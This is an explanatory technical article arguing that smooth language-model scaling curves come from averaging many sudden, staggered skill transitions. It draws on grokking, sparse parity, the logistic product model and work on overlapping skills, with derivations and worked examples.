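# Overlapping skills in natural text as an explanation for smooth scaling curves

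## Smooth loss curves and the sudden learning of skills

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, its average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Small neural networks trained on artificial problems, however, often make almost no progress for a long time and then master the problem quickly. One explanation is that an artificial problem involves one skill, or a few separate ones, while ordinary text involves a huge number of overlapping skills. On this view, a language model also learns each skill suddenly, but the sudden gains don't show in its average error.

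### Loss and scaling curves

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) describes the training task as predicting the next word of a text from, say, the previous 500 words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss on that prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, since 1/8 is 2 to the power of −3. If a later version of the model gives it a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. With a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

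Loss curves usually show the aggregate loss, which is the average over a large sample of tokens. Suppose a model learns a fact about capitals that lowers the loss by 2 bits on each of 10 tokens in a sample of 10,000. The aggregate loss falls by only 0.002 bits, which is too small a change to notice on a graph even if the model learned the fact suddenly.

A scaling curve plots loss (or accuracy) against some measure of how much went into the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the usual form as

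$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $a$ can be the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls, $k$ sets the scale, and $E$ is a floor. Researchers often attribute the floor to the entropy of natural text, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes: earlier words do not settle the next one, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. The first term is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. It makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

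The exponents are small. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent of about 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They fitted six of the seven models and left out the largest, which did not follow the trend. At that exponent, doubling the size of the model cuts the power-law term by between 5 and 6 percent, and halving the term takes a model roughly four thousand times larger.

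The rate of improvement along the power law is $\alpha k\,a^{-\alpha-1}$, which shrinks at every point, so each further step brings slightly less improvement than the one before. There is never a plateau followed by faster progress. An S-shaped curve is also smooth in the mathematical sense, but it does have a plateau followed by acceleration. An explanation of smooth scaling must account for why the aggregate loss of language models mostly lacks this pattern.

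### Sudden learning on toy tasks

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports the same pattern across a range of toy tasks, which are artificial training problems whose skills the experimenter defines and keeps separate. In one task, a shallow transformer (a small version of the architecture behind current language models) has to compute the sums in a window that moves along a row of numbers. Its performance stays mediocre for many training steps, then improves to the optimum very quickly.

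The best-studied case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100 percent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data, then climbed to nearly 100 percent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

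In grokking, a network improves suddenly on unseen examples after a delay, and only the suddenness matters for language models. The delay occurs because the network has so little data that it can memorise its examples first. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, the loss still fell sharply, but it fell on seen and unseen pairs at the same time. Because language models are rarely trained on the same passage more than a few times, Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, doubted that grokking itself is very relevant to these models.

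The score also jumps more suddenly than the underlying mechanism develops. In the clock-face network, the mechanism that solves the problem formed gradually, between roughly the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the training data, while the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed.

Large models also learn individual abilities suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that capabilities of language models emerge abruptly, at varying points in training. The usual contrast between small and large models therefore mixes a difference in size with a difference in what is measured. The toy curve typically follows one ability, while the language-model curve averages over everything in the text. A fair comparison would be between a toy skill and a single skill of a large model, but this is much harder because nobody has a list of the skills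 in natural text.

### The argument in five premises

A skill is any piece of knowledge or computation that improves prediction on some set of tokens, and its transition is the part of the loss curve where most of that improvement happens. The steps of the explanation are listed below, each with the question that tests it.

1. A model learns each skill in a sharp transition. *Why does a single isolated skill arrive suddenly, and does the reason carry over from toy tasks to real text?*
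2. Toy tasks contain few skills and keep them apart. *This is true by construction, so the test is what happens to the jumps when skills multiply or share parts of the network.*
3. Natural text contains very many skills, and they overlap. *Can anyone separate the skills that contribute to one prediction?*
4. The transitions come at different times. *When does the loss on individual tokens of real text drop?*
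5. Their average is therefore smooth. *When do the transitions average into a smooth curve, and could the curve be smooth for reasons that involve no separate skills at all?*

The "therefore" in the last premise needs a further assumption, because premises 1 to 4 could all hold and still yield a smooth curve that is not a power law. To get the power law, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues adds the assumption that the frequencies with which text uses the various skills also follow a power law. The conclusion could also be true if premise 1 is false, since a sum of many gradual improvements is smooth too. A smooth aggregate curve is therefore no evidence that individual skills are learned suddenly, and that evidence has to come from finer-grained measurements.

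Two toy experiments show how much depends on Premise 4. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with fresh examples at every step. The answer has six digits, and each digit went through its own transition. The average loss showed a series of bumps, but no separate bump for the second digit. That digit's loss dropped at around step 270, while the first digit's transition, which had begun near step 150, was still finishing, so the overlap of just two transitions was enough to hide one of them.

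The other task was to find the one large number in a sequence and repeat it, which amounts to learning ten separate rules. Nanda and Lieberum saw a separate transition for each rule, but all ten happened at about the same time, so the total loss fell in a single sharp drop instead of a smooth curve.

In five-digit addition, the order of the transitions varied from run to run, although the first two digits tended to be learned first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that language models learn skills in a stable order that is consistent across models, with component skills emerging before the skills that need them. The averaging argument is compatible with both findings because it needs the transitions to be spread out, but not to follow a particular order.

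### Where the idea comes from

The mathematical point that many sudden transitions can add up to a smooth curve is older than the debate about language models. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) credits a 2019 paper by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli with showing it.

As a claim about language models, the idea appears in full in Nanda and Lieberum's post of August 2022, under the heading "Speculation: Phase Changes are Everywhere". They call a transition a phase change. They reason from circuits, which are parts of a network that together carry out a recognisable algorithm. A circuit usually has several components, and each is useful only if the others are present. Early in training the others barely exist, so the pressure to improve any one component is weak. As one improves, improving the rest reduces the loss more,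 and progress speeds up until the circuit is complete. Their standard example is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences. They argued that if a large model consists mostly of such circuits, transitions must be happening throughout training, and the loss curve is the sum of a great many tiny ones. They added that scaling laws may follow from the statistics of the circuits.

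They felt confident in the toy results but described the extension to other settings as more speculative. That caution fits the evidence they listed, which consists of the addition and ten-rule tasks, induction heads in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, sudden gains on particular tasks as models grow, and a burst of chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero around training step 32,000. All of this evidence concerns toy tasks or particular kinds of ability, and none of it comes from breaking down a language model's aggregate loss and finding the transitions within it.

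The 2023 paper by Nanda, Chan and colleagues grew out of this post, and people often attribute the conjecture to the paper. Kangaslahti and colleagues, for instance, credit the paper with the phrase "phase transitions are everywhere", which comes from the post. The paper is more cautious. Its main text covers only modular addition, and an appendix hypothesizes that transitions are "inherent to composition", which is the same argument about mutually dependent components. That hypothesis supports premise 1, but the argument from there to the smooth curve of a large model comes from the post.

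In 2023, Michaud and colleagues developed the general picture into a quantitative theory, in which smooth scaling laws "average over small discrete jumps in model performance". Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the idea to individual examples, where the loss on a single example may itself be a sum of several S-curves with different timing.

### Many skills and overlapping skills

Several of these works explicitly contrast toy tasks with natural text, though not all in the same way. Three of them focus on the number of skills. Nanda and Lieberum write that transitions are directly visible in toy problems because one or a few circuits are enough to solve them. The 2023 paper similarly contrasts its single circuit with the larger and more numerous circuits of bigger models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) studies a model that learns facts about invented people, and finds a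 plateau during which the circuit for recalling facts forms. The paper notes that this is an isolated task, and speculates that in natural text, with its "multi-task nature", each task keeps its own plateau and abrupt transition.

In Michaud and colleagues' toy dataset of many small parity puzzles, every prediction depends on a single skill. They call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. On natural text, they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which they took to suggest that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several overlapping skills contribute to the same prediction.

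The claim that loss curves are smooth because there are many skills is separate from the claim that they are smooth because skills overlap, but the argument as people usually put it combines the two in premise 3. Suppose a model is tested on 100 tokens and learns two skills at different times. In the first case, one skill saves 2 bits on each of the first 50 tokens, and the other saves 2 bits on each of the last 50. In the second case, each skill saves 1 bit on all 100 tokens. The average loss per token falls by 1 bit at each transition in both cases, so the two aggregate curves are identical. The curve for each individual token has one step in the first case and two in the second.

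The same holds for any number of skills, provided their savings on a token simply add up. The aggregate loss is then

$$L(a) = L_0 - \sum_s B_s\,\sigma_s(a)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before the model has learned any of the skills, $\sigma_s(a)$ rises from 0 to 1 as it learns skill $s$, and $B_s$ is what that skill saves per token, averaged over the whole sample. It makes no difference which tokens the savings fall on. Under this assumption overlap contributes nothing to the smoothness of the aggregate curve. Number and timing do all the work, together with the condition that no single $B_s$ is so large that its transition shows. Overlap can change the aggregate only where savings fail to add up, for instance where two skills supply the same information, or where neither is any use without the other.

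Overlap could explain why the loss on a single token also often falls gradually. Averaging over separate predictions cannot explain this, since there is only one prediction. Kangaslahti and colleagues treat averaging and overlap separately. They first split the aggregate loss into the losses on individual examples, and then split the loss on each example into contributions from different directions of change in the network's weights.

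The evidence for overlap holds only if skills are all-or-nothing, as Michaud and colleagues hypothesize. They infer from a token's gradual loss curve that it depends on several skills, but a token that depends on one slowly learned skill would also have a gradual curve.

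## Why a single isolated skill is learned suddenly in toy tasks

To study how a network learns a single skill, researchers often train it on sparse parity, a task that contains only one. The network takes a string of bits and outputs whether the bits in a few fixed positions add up to an even or an odd number. Most networks stay at chance level for a long time and then solve the task quickly. This happens because a partly learned solution hardly lowers the loss, and because the parts of the solution speed up each other's growth.

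### The sparse parity problem

If the relevant positions in the string 01101001 are 2, 5 and 8, the bits there are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer is "odd". Flipping any one of these three bits would change the answer, while the other five bits have no effect on it. The network is trained only on strings and answers, and must learn the positions from them. There are 56 possible sets of three positions in an 8-bit string and 19,600 in a 50-bit string.

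Finding only some of the right positions doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a network has found positions 2 and 5 but not 8, and answers with the parity of those two bits. It is right whenever bit 8 is 0 and wrong whenever bit 8 is 1, so it is right on half of random strings. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that the parities of two different sets of positions are uncorrelated over random strings. Accuracy therefore stays at chance until the network has exactly the right set.

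Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four relevant positions. With almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. Two results suggest that the drop does not come from a random search hitting the right set of positions. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they received different examples.

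Training instead picks up a weak signal present from the start. The gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the weights, differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions. In the simplest case analysed, a single neuron with equal weights on all $n$ bits, the difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $k$ is the number of relevant positions, so it is on the order of 1/50 for 50 bits and three relevant positions. Training gradually amplifies this signal, but the loss barely changes until late. During this plateau, progress was visible in a measure of how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

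The suddenness depends on the network as well as the task. Wide two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to the $k$-th power had no plateau, and their error fell roughly in a straight line from the start.

### One skill for every input

Michaud and colleagues introduced a multitask version of sparse parity with many subtasks, each with its own set of relevant positions. The input begins with one control bit per subtask, exactly one of which is 1, followed by the task bits. In their example, the second control bit is 1 and subtask 2 uses positions 2 and 7, so the answer is the parity of those two task bits. What the network has learned about the other subtasks is irrelevant to this input. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each one.

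Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, built a mathematical model of this task. They write skill $k$ as a function of the subtask number $i$ and the task bits $x$:

$$g_k(i,x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } i=k \text{ and the relevant bits add up to an even number}\\ -1 & \text{if } i=k \text{ and they add up to an odd number}\\ 0 & \text{if } i\neq k\end{cases}$$

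On any input, only one of the skill functions is nonzero, so the product of two different skill functions is always zero. The skills are mutually exclusive, which is stronger than being uncorrelated, because two uncorrelated skills could still both contribute to the same prediction.

The total loss therefore splits into separate pieces:

$$L=\sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the use frequency of skill $k$ (the share of inputs on which its control bit is 1), and $L_k$ is the loss on those inputs. In the model, $L_k$ depends only on how well the network has learned skill $k$, so each skill has its own learning curve, unaffected by progress on the others. The use frequency matters only because it sets how much training the skill gets. In an ordinary network the skills share hidden neurons, so they are not fully independent, and whether the model still applies needs to be tested.

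### Where the S-shape comes from

For an input that needs skill $k$, the correct output is $S\,g_k$, where $S$ is a fixed target size. The model's output is $a_k b_k\,g_k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are two adjustable numbers that act as weights in two successive layers. Their product $R = a_k b_k$ is the strength of the skill. The skill function $g_k$ is built in, so training doesn't have to find the relevant positions and only has to raise $R$ from near zero to $S$.

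The loss on these inputs is $\tfrac12(S-ab)^2$, leaving out the index $k$. Gradient descent changes each factor in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dT}=\eta p\,b\,(S-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dT}=\eta p\,a\,(S-ab)$$

The speed of $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the speed of $b$ is proportional to $a$. While both are small, both move slowly, and as either one grows, the other speeds up. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

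$$\frac{dR}{dT}=\eta p\,(a^2+b^2)(S-R)=2\eta p\,R\,(S-R)$$

This is the equation for logistic growth, which also describes a population that multiplies until it runs out of room. Its solution is

$$\frac{R}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{S}{R_0}-1\right)e^{-2\eta pST}}$$

where:

- $R$ is the strength of the skill after training time $T$;
- $S$ is the strength at which the skill is complete;
- $R_0$ is the strength at the start, which must lie between 0 and $S$;
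- $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step;
- $p$ is the skill's use frequency.

Early on, $R$ is tiny compared with $S$ and grows by a nearly constant percentage per step. A skill that starts at one millionth of its full strength needs about twenty doublings to reach it, and after the first sixteen it is still below 7 percent. Those sixteen doublings look like a plateau on a graph, although the skill's percentage growth rate is at its highest during them.

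If a single adjustable number replaced the product, the solution would be $R = S(1-e^{-\eta pT})$, which is steepest at the start and has no initial plateau. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term "dynamical feedback principle" for the way layers speed up each other's learning. They note that it fails when one factor starts much larger than the other, because the larger one then hardly moves and the smaller one approaches its target as it would in a single-factor model. The S-shape therefore requires both factors to start small and similar in size.

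### How sudden the transition is

To put numbers on this, set $S = 1$ and $2\eta = 1$. The skill reaches half its full strength at

$$T_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/R_0-1)}{p}$$

It passes 10 percent when $T = (\ln(1/R_0-1)-\ln 9)/p$ and 90 percent when $T = (\ln(1/R_0-1)+\ln 9)/p$. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes $2\ln 9/p$, or about $4.4/p$.

| Starting strength $R_0$ | Use frequency $p$ | Time to 10% | Midpoint | Time to 90% | Width as share of midpoint |
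|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 68 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 240 | 460 | 679 | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 116 | 138 | 160 | 32% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,162 | 1,382 | 1,601 | 32% |

A skill that is ten times rarer is learned ten times later, and its transition takes ten times as many steps. But on a logarithmic time axis, which scaling plots often use, both transitions have the same shape, with the rarer skill's further to the right.

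The starting strength has a larger effect on how sudden the transition looks. When $R_0 = 0.01$, the transition lasts almost as long as the wait for the midpoint, and few people would call that a jump. When $R_0 = 10^{-6}$, the wait is three times as long but the transition takes no longer, so it stands out much more. The transition is also slightly shorter when measured by the loss, which is proportional to $(1-R)^2$ and falls from 90 to 10 percent of its initial value in about $3.7/p$, compared with $4.4/p$ for the transition in $R$.

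Whether two skills are learned one after the other also depends on their starting strength. If both start at 0.01, the second must be at least 2.8 times rarer than the first to stay below 10 percent until the first reaches 90 percent. If both start at one millionth, it only needs to be 1.4 times rarer. The transitions of skills with similar frequencies overlap in time, even when the skills have nothing in common.

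This is a reason for caution about natural text, because nobody knows the starting strength of a typical skill in a language model. A skill that reuses parts the language model has already learned might start well above one percent, and the model described here would then predict gradual learning.

### The model compared with a trained network

Nam and colleagues tested the model on an ordinary two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons. The network learned five parity skills, each depending on 3 of 32 task bits. About 59 percent of the inputs used the first skill and 4.5 percent used the fifth, so the model predicts that the fifth takes about thirteen times as long to learn.

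A real network has to discover the relevant bits, which the model is given from the start. One constant added to the model accounts for this by slowing its learning. Fitting the constant to a network that learned a single skill gave a slowdown by a factor of 22. With the constant fixed at that value, the model was used to predict the curves of all five skills in the larger task. The skills in the network began to appear at about the predicted times.

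However, the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. It builds a parity function out of several hidden neurons, each of which follows a roughly S-shaped curve, and the slowest neurons prolong the end of the transition. In a small network with three hidden neurons, one neuron took about twice as long as the other two. So even an isolated skill in a toy task can be a sum of several smaller transitions.

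They made similar predictions for the amount of data and the size of the network, again with one constant fitted to a single skill. Learning a skill took about 800 examples and about four hidden neurons. With too little data, the network learned even less than predicted, so the transition was sharper. Predictions for network size were less reliable because the network did not always learn the most common skills first. In one run with ten hidden neurons, it learned most of the fourth skill and none of the third.

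In a transformer trained on the same task, the time at which a skill began to appear was inversely proportional to its frequency, as the model predicts. This is good evidence about timing, but only for skills that are equally hard, since all five were parities of three bits and differed only in frequency. Skills in natural text presumably also differ a great deal in difficulty, in which case frequency alone would not determine when a language model learns them.

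### Skills with more than two parts

The feedback between $a$ and $b$ is the simplest case of an effect that Nanda and Lieberum described in circuits, whose components are useful only together. One example is an attention head, which moves information from one token to another in a transformer. Two of its weight matrices determine which earlier token it attends to, and two more determine what it copies from there. The head is useless if any of the four is far from correct.

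The starting strength may also be so small because a skill needs several components. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.1. If a skill needs two such directions to be right, the product of their overlaps is about 0.01, and with four it is about 0.0001. A skill with more components therefore starts weaker and has a longer plateau.

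With three or more factors, the acceleration is even stronger. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network for sparse parity that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own block of bits with exactly one relevant bit. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all of them start at 1, each follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{k-1}$$

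For $k = 3$ the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. The weight reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and grows without limit as the time approaches 1. If each block has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits add random noise of about 100 to each sum. The output therefore only begins to reflect the parity when the relevant weight reaches roughly 100, after 99 percent of the time has passed. They proved that for any $k$ of at least 3, the share of training time this network spends at an error of 49 percent or more approaches 100 percent as the blocks get longer.

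Needing several components at once makes a sudden drop in loss likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a network has to learn a large matrix as a product of two others. If the target matrix involves only a few independent directions, the loss falls a little while the useless parts of the starting weights shrink, then plateaus, then drops steeply. If the target involves as many directions as the space has dimensions, the starting weights already overlap with it, so each direction gets a useful signal from the beginning. Different directions also grow at different rates, which blurs the transition. In this second case, plain gradient descent produces no plateau, and the end of the loss curve looks like a power law. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, still produces a plateau.

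### Progress before the loss drops

If components develop during the plateau, it should be possible to find them there. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in transformers trained on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition, breadth-first search (visiting the points of a network in order of distance) and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. The models saw each training example at most once, so the delay was not grokking. On six tasks, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation fell slowly or not at all as computation increased, and then fell steeply.

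For some of the tasks, Naidu and colleagues listed intermediate quantities that the standard algorithm computes, such as the carry bits in addition. They then trained probes, which are simple linear models, to predict these quantities from the network's internal activity. Probes could predict some of them well before the loss dropped, and better than they could from an otherwise identical network with random weights. Naidu and colleagues call these quantities quiet features. They appeared both across separate models trained with increasing budgets and within single training runs.

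Their explanation is that the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some of the steps right doesn't yet prevent wrong answers. In binary addition, each digit of the result is the parity of three bits: the two input digits in that column and the carry. A network that computes the carry but doesn't combine it with the other two bits can only guess the digit, like the network that had found two of the three positions in sparse parity. Partial learning probably helps more with text, where a model that has learned only that the next word is a city can already give "Paris" a higher probability than before.

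Sequence length also mattered. When the models had to find the largest sum among only 8 numbers, the loss showed no separate slow and fast phases. Those appeared only with longer sequences. This fits the idea that plateaus occur when a model has to get many parts right, although longer sequences are also harder in other ways.

To check that the networks use the quiet features, Naidu and colleagues erased them from the internal activity. In 16-bit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. In breadth-first search, erasing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Erasing another addition feature, the next digit of the first number, made no difference at 16 bits but raised the loss to 0.79 at 32 bits.

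Losses on the addition task were so low before erasure that those networks must already have solved it. The experiment therefore shows that a network relies on these features once it has solved the task, but not whether their presence during the plateau caused the later drop. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the drop, in models with larger training budgets. Those models may have switched to a different internal representation, but the experiments did not test this.

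## What changes when one prediction draws on several skills

In multitask sparse parity, a control bit selects the one skill that an input needs. Ordinary text has no control bits. A reader can often guess the next word in several ways, and a language model that has learned any one of them may already have a lower loss on that word. How that loss falls during training then depends on how the skills combine, and some ways of combining them produce a single sharp drop however many skills are involved.

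### Single-skill and many-skill predictions

Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. They took the terms from genetics, where cystic fibrosis depends on one gene and height depends on many genes that each shift it slightly. In their account the difference is a matter of degree, since some predictions depend on one quantum (their name for an indivisible skill), some on a few and others on many.

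Three different skills can help a model predict the word "Paris" after "Anna grew up in Paris, so she was quick to answer that the capital of France is". Grammar narrows the options to a name or a description. A model that has learned the capitals of Europe can recall the name, and one that has learned no geography could still repeat the city mentioned earlier in the sentence. A model might learn these skills at very different points in training.

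Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give a general way to describe such a token. Let $K$ be the set of relevant skills that the model has learned so far, and let $B(K)$ be the lowest loss it can reach on the token with only those skills. If the model learns each skill suddenly, the loss on the token at point $a$ in training is approximately

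$$\ell(a)=B(K(a))$$

This is a staircase with steps that can occur only when a skill is learned, and the function $B$ determines the height of each step. A step can have zero height, so a token that uses three skills may have fewer than three visible drops.

### Three ways for skills to combine

Suppose a token has 64 equally likely candidates, so the loss starts at 6 bits, and the model learns three relevant skills at times 10, 100 and 1,000.

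In the additive case, each skill rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates, so their number goes from 64 to 16, then 4, then 1. Because loss is logarithmic, each fourfold cut reduces it by 2 bits, and these reductions add. Each skill reduces the loss by the same amount regardless of the order in which the model learns them.

The skills might instead be useful only in combination, like the relevant bits of a parity. Then the model can't narrow down the 64 candidates until it has learned all three skills. If the skills are redundant, any one of them is enough to identify the word, so learning the other two doesn't improve the prediction further.

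| Stage of training | Additive | All three needed | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| 10 to 100 | 4 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| After 1,000 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Redundant skills would still produce only one step if they didn't identify the word completely. If all three ruled out the same 48 candidates, the loss would drop from 6 to 4 bits at time 10 and stay there.

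Improvement on a single token can be spread over training only if each new skill removes some of the loss that earlier skills left. It can't be spread out if any one of the skills is enough to predict the token, or if all of them are required. This matters for the claim that natural text has smooth scaling curves because its skills overlap. "Overlap" often suggests that several skills supply the same information, and that kind of overlap makes a token's loss drop earlier but not more gradually.

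Even in the additive case, three skills produce a staircase with long flat stretches. The curve is smooth only if the transitions are close enough together to leave no gaps between them. In the product model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that starts at one millionth of its full strength goes from 10 to 90 percent of that strength while training time grows by a factor of about 1.4. About 14 such skills, placed end to end, would cover training times from 10 to 1,000. If skills start at one percent of full strength, the factor is about 2.8, and four or five skills are enough. A smooth curve on a single token therefore needs either many additive skills or a few that are each learned fairly gradually.

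### When a skill's value depends on what the model already knows

Most real combinations probably fall between these three cases. Minniti and colleagues work through a simple example, the logical operation NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. With two random input bits, the output is 1 three quarters of the time. A model that has neither input can still learn this proportion, which gives it a loss of about 0.81 bits.

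Now suppose the model has learned to compute only one input. Half the time that input is 0, so the output must be 1 and the loss is zero. The other half of the time the output depends on the unknown input and the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. Once the model can compute both inputs, the loss falls to zero.

The first skill learned therefore saves about 0.31 bits and the second saves 0.5 bits, regardless of which skill comes first. If the operation were exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, the first skill would save nothing and the second would save 1 bit. The two skills are the same in both tasks, so the savings differ only because the answer combines them differently.

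Minniti and colleagues trained a small network on 32 NAND tasks. Each task combined its own bit with the parity of three bits, and groups of eight tasks shared the same parity. In the task they followed most closely, the network learned the task's own bit by step 750, where learning a skill means passing 80 percent on a measure of it. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than ten thousand steps. The network answered every test input correctly at step 11,400, but the measure of the shared parity didn't pass 80 percent until step 12,550, so the measure is evidently only a rough guide to when a skill is complete.

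The plateau was at the predicted height, which is good evidence that partial knowledge can produce a staircase on a single type of input. But this was one run on an artificial task, and Minniti and colleagues caution that the result does not show the network computes the two parts separately.

Addition has a different kind of dependence. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that a digit of a sum can require two skills, adding the digits in its column and carrying from the column on its right. For random numbers, a model with neither skill faces ten equally likely digits, so its loss is 3.3 bits. If it learns to add the column but can't tell whether there is a carry, two digits remain, with nearly equal probabilities, and the loss falls to about 1 bit. Learning to carry then reduces the loss to about zero.

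If the model learns to compute the carry first, that skill doesn't improve the prediction on its own, as in binary addition. Learning to add the column then removes all 3.3 bits of loss at once. The order in which the model learns the two skills therefore determines whether the loss falls in one step or two.

The sentence about Anna mixes several of these patterns. The fact about France and the earlier mention of Paris give the model much the same information. Grammar helps a model that knows neither, but adds little for a model that already expects "Paris". If Anna had grown up in Lyon, copying the city from earlier in the sentence would make the prediction worse. A newly learned skill can therefore raise the loss on a token until the model learns when not to use it.

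### Adding scores is different from adding savings

There is some evidence that language models combine partial contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) used a small dataset to examine how models recall known facts about a subject. It found several distinct mechanisms whose effects add up to the correct answer. No single mechanism is enough on its own, and their sum is much more robust than any one of them.

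When several mechanisms raise the score of the same token, the loss they save together generally isn't the sum of what each would save alone. A language model gives every token a score, and converts the scores to probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose 64 tokens start with equal scores, and three mechanisms each add 3 to the score of the correct token. The loss falls from 6 bits to about 2.0, then 0.2, then 0.01. Each mechanism adds the same amount to the score, but the first saves about 4.0 bits, the second 1.8 and the third 0.2.

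The third mechanism barely lowers the loss, because the model already gives the correct token a probability close to 1. If the three mechanisms were learned at times 10, 100 and 1,000, two thirds of the improvement would come at time 10 and only 3 percent at time 1,000. Mechanisms that all raise the score of the same token therefore smooth its loss curve less than their number suggests. The mechanisms would have to exclude different wrong answers to reduce the loss by 2 bits each, as in the example with 64 candidates.

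### Overlapping skill functions in the product model

Sharing predictions can also change when the model learns each skill. In Nam and colleagues' model, every input uses exactly one skill, so the skills develop independently. They note that the model can represent skills that add together, and they leave "complex skills" in language to future work. The calculation in this part is not in their paper, but extends their equations to skills that share inputs.

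As before, each skill has a function $g_k$ that is 1 or −1 on the inputs that use it and 0 elsewhere. The correct output is the sum of the skill functions, each multiplied by $S$, and the model's output is the same sum with the current strengths $R_k$ in place of $S$. Let $G_{kj}$ be the average of the product $g_k g_j$ over all inputs. For a single skill, $G_{kk}$ is the skill's use frequency $p_k$. For two different skills, $G_{kj}$ is positive if their functions usually have the same sign on the inputs they share, and negative if they usually have opposite signs.

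The average squared error is then

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k\sum_j G_{kj}\,(S-R_k)(S-R_j)$$

The force on skill $k$, meaning how fast the loss falls as $R_k$ rises, is

$$F_k=\sum_j G_{kj}\,(S-R_j)$$

Each strength is still a product of two weights. If the two weights start equal, the strength grows at the rate $2\eta R_k F_k$. When no skills share inputs, this reduces to the logistic equation for an isolated skill. When skills overlap, the force on a skill also depends on how much of the other skills the model has yet to learn.

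For two skills, set $S=1$ and $2\eta=1$, and write $c$ for the overlap $G_{12}$. The equations become

$$\frac{dR_1}{dT}=R_1\big[p_1(1-R_1)+c(1-R_2)\big]$$

$$\frac{dR_2}{dT}=R_2\big[p_2(1-R_2)+c(1-R_1)\big]$$

Suppose 10 percent of predictions use skill 1, 5 percent use skill 2, and both skills start at one millionth of full strength. If half of the predictions that use skill 2 also use skill 1, and the two skills always push in the same direction on those predictions, then $c=0.025$.

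While both skills are tiny, skill 2 grows at 7.5 percent per unit of time, compared with 5 percent without overlap, and skill 1 grows at 12.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Both grow faster because the output on the shared inputs falls short by the contributions of both skills, so training pushes harder on each.

Skill 1 then overshoots 1 and levels off at a strength of $1+c/p_1$, or 1.25, because a stronger skill 1 partly makes up for the missing skill 2 on the shared inputs. This leaves less error for skill 2 to correct, so skill 2's growth rate falls to $p_2-c^2/p_1$, about 4.4 percent, which is lower than it would have been without overlap. As skill 2 develops, skill 1 drops back to 1.

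Adding up the growth over these two periods gives the learning times:

$$T_1\approx\frac{\ln(1/R_0)}{p_1+c},\qquad T_2\approx\ln(1/R_0)\,\frac{p_1-c}{p_1p_2-c^2}$$

These formulas assume that skill 1 is more common than skill 2, that both start at the same tiny strength $R_0$, and that any negative overlap is smaller than $p_2$. They leave out the time the transitions take, which causes an error of up to about 3 percent in the examples below.

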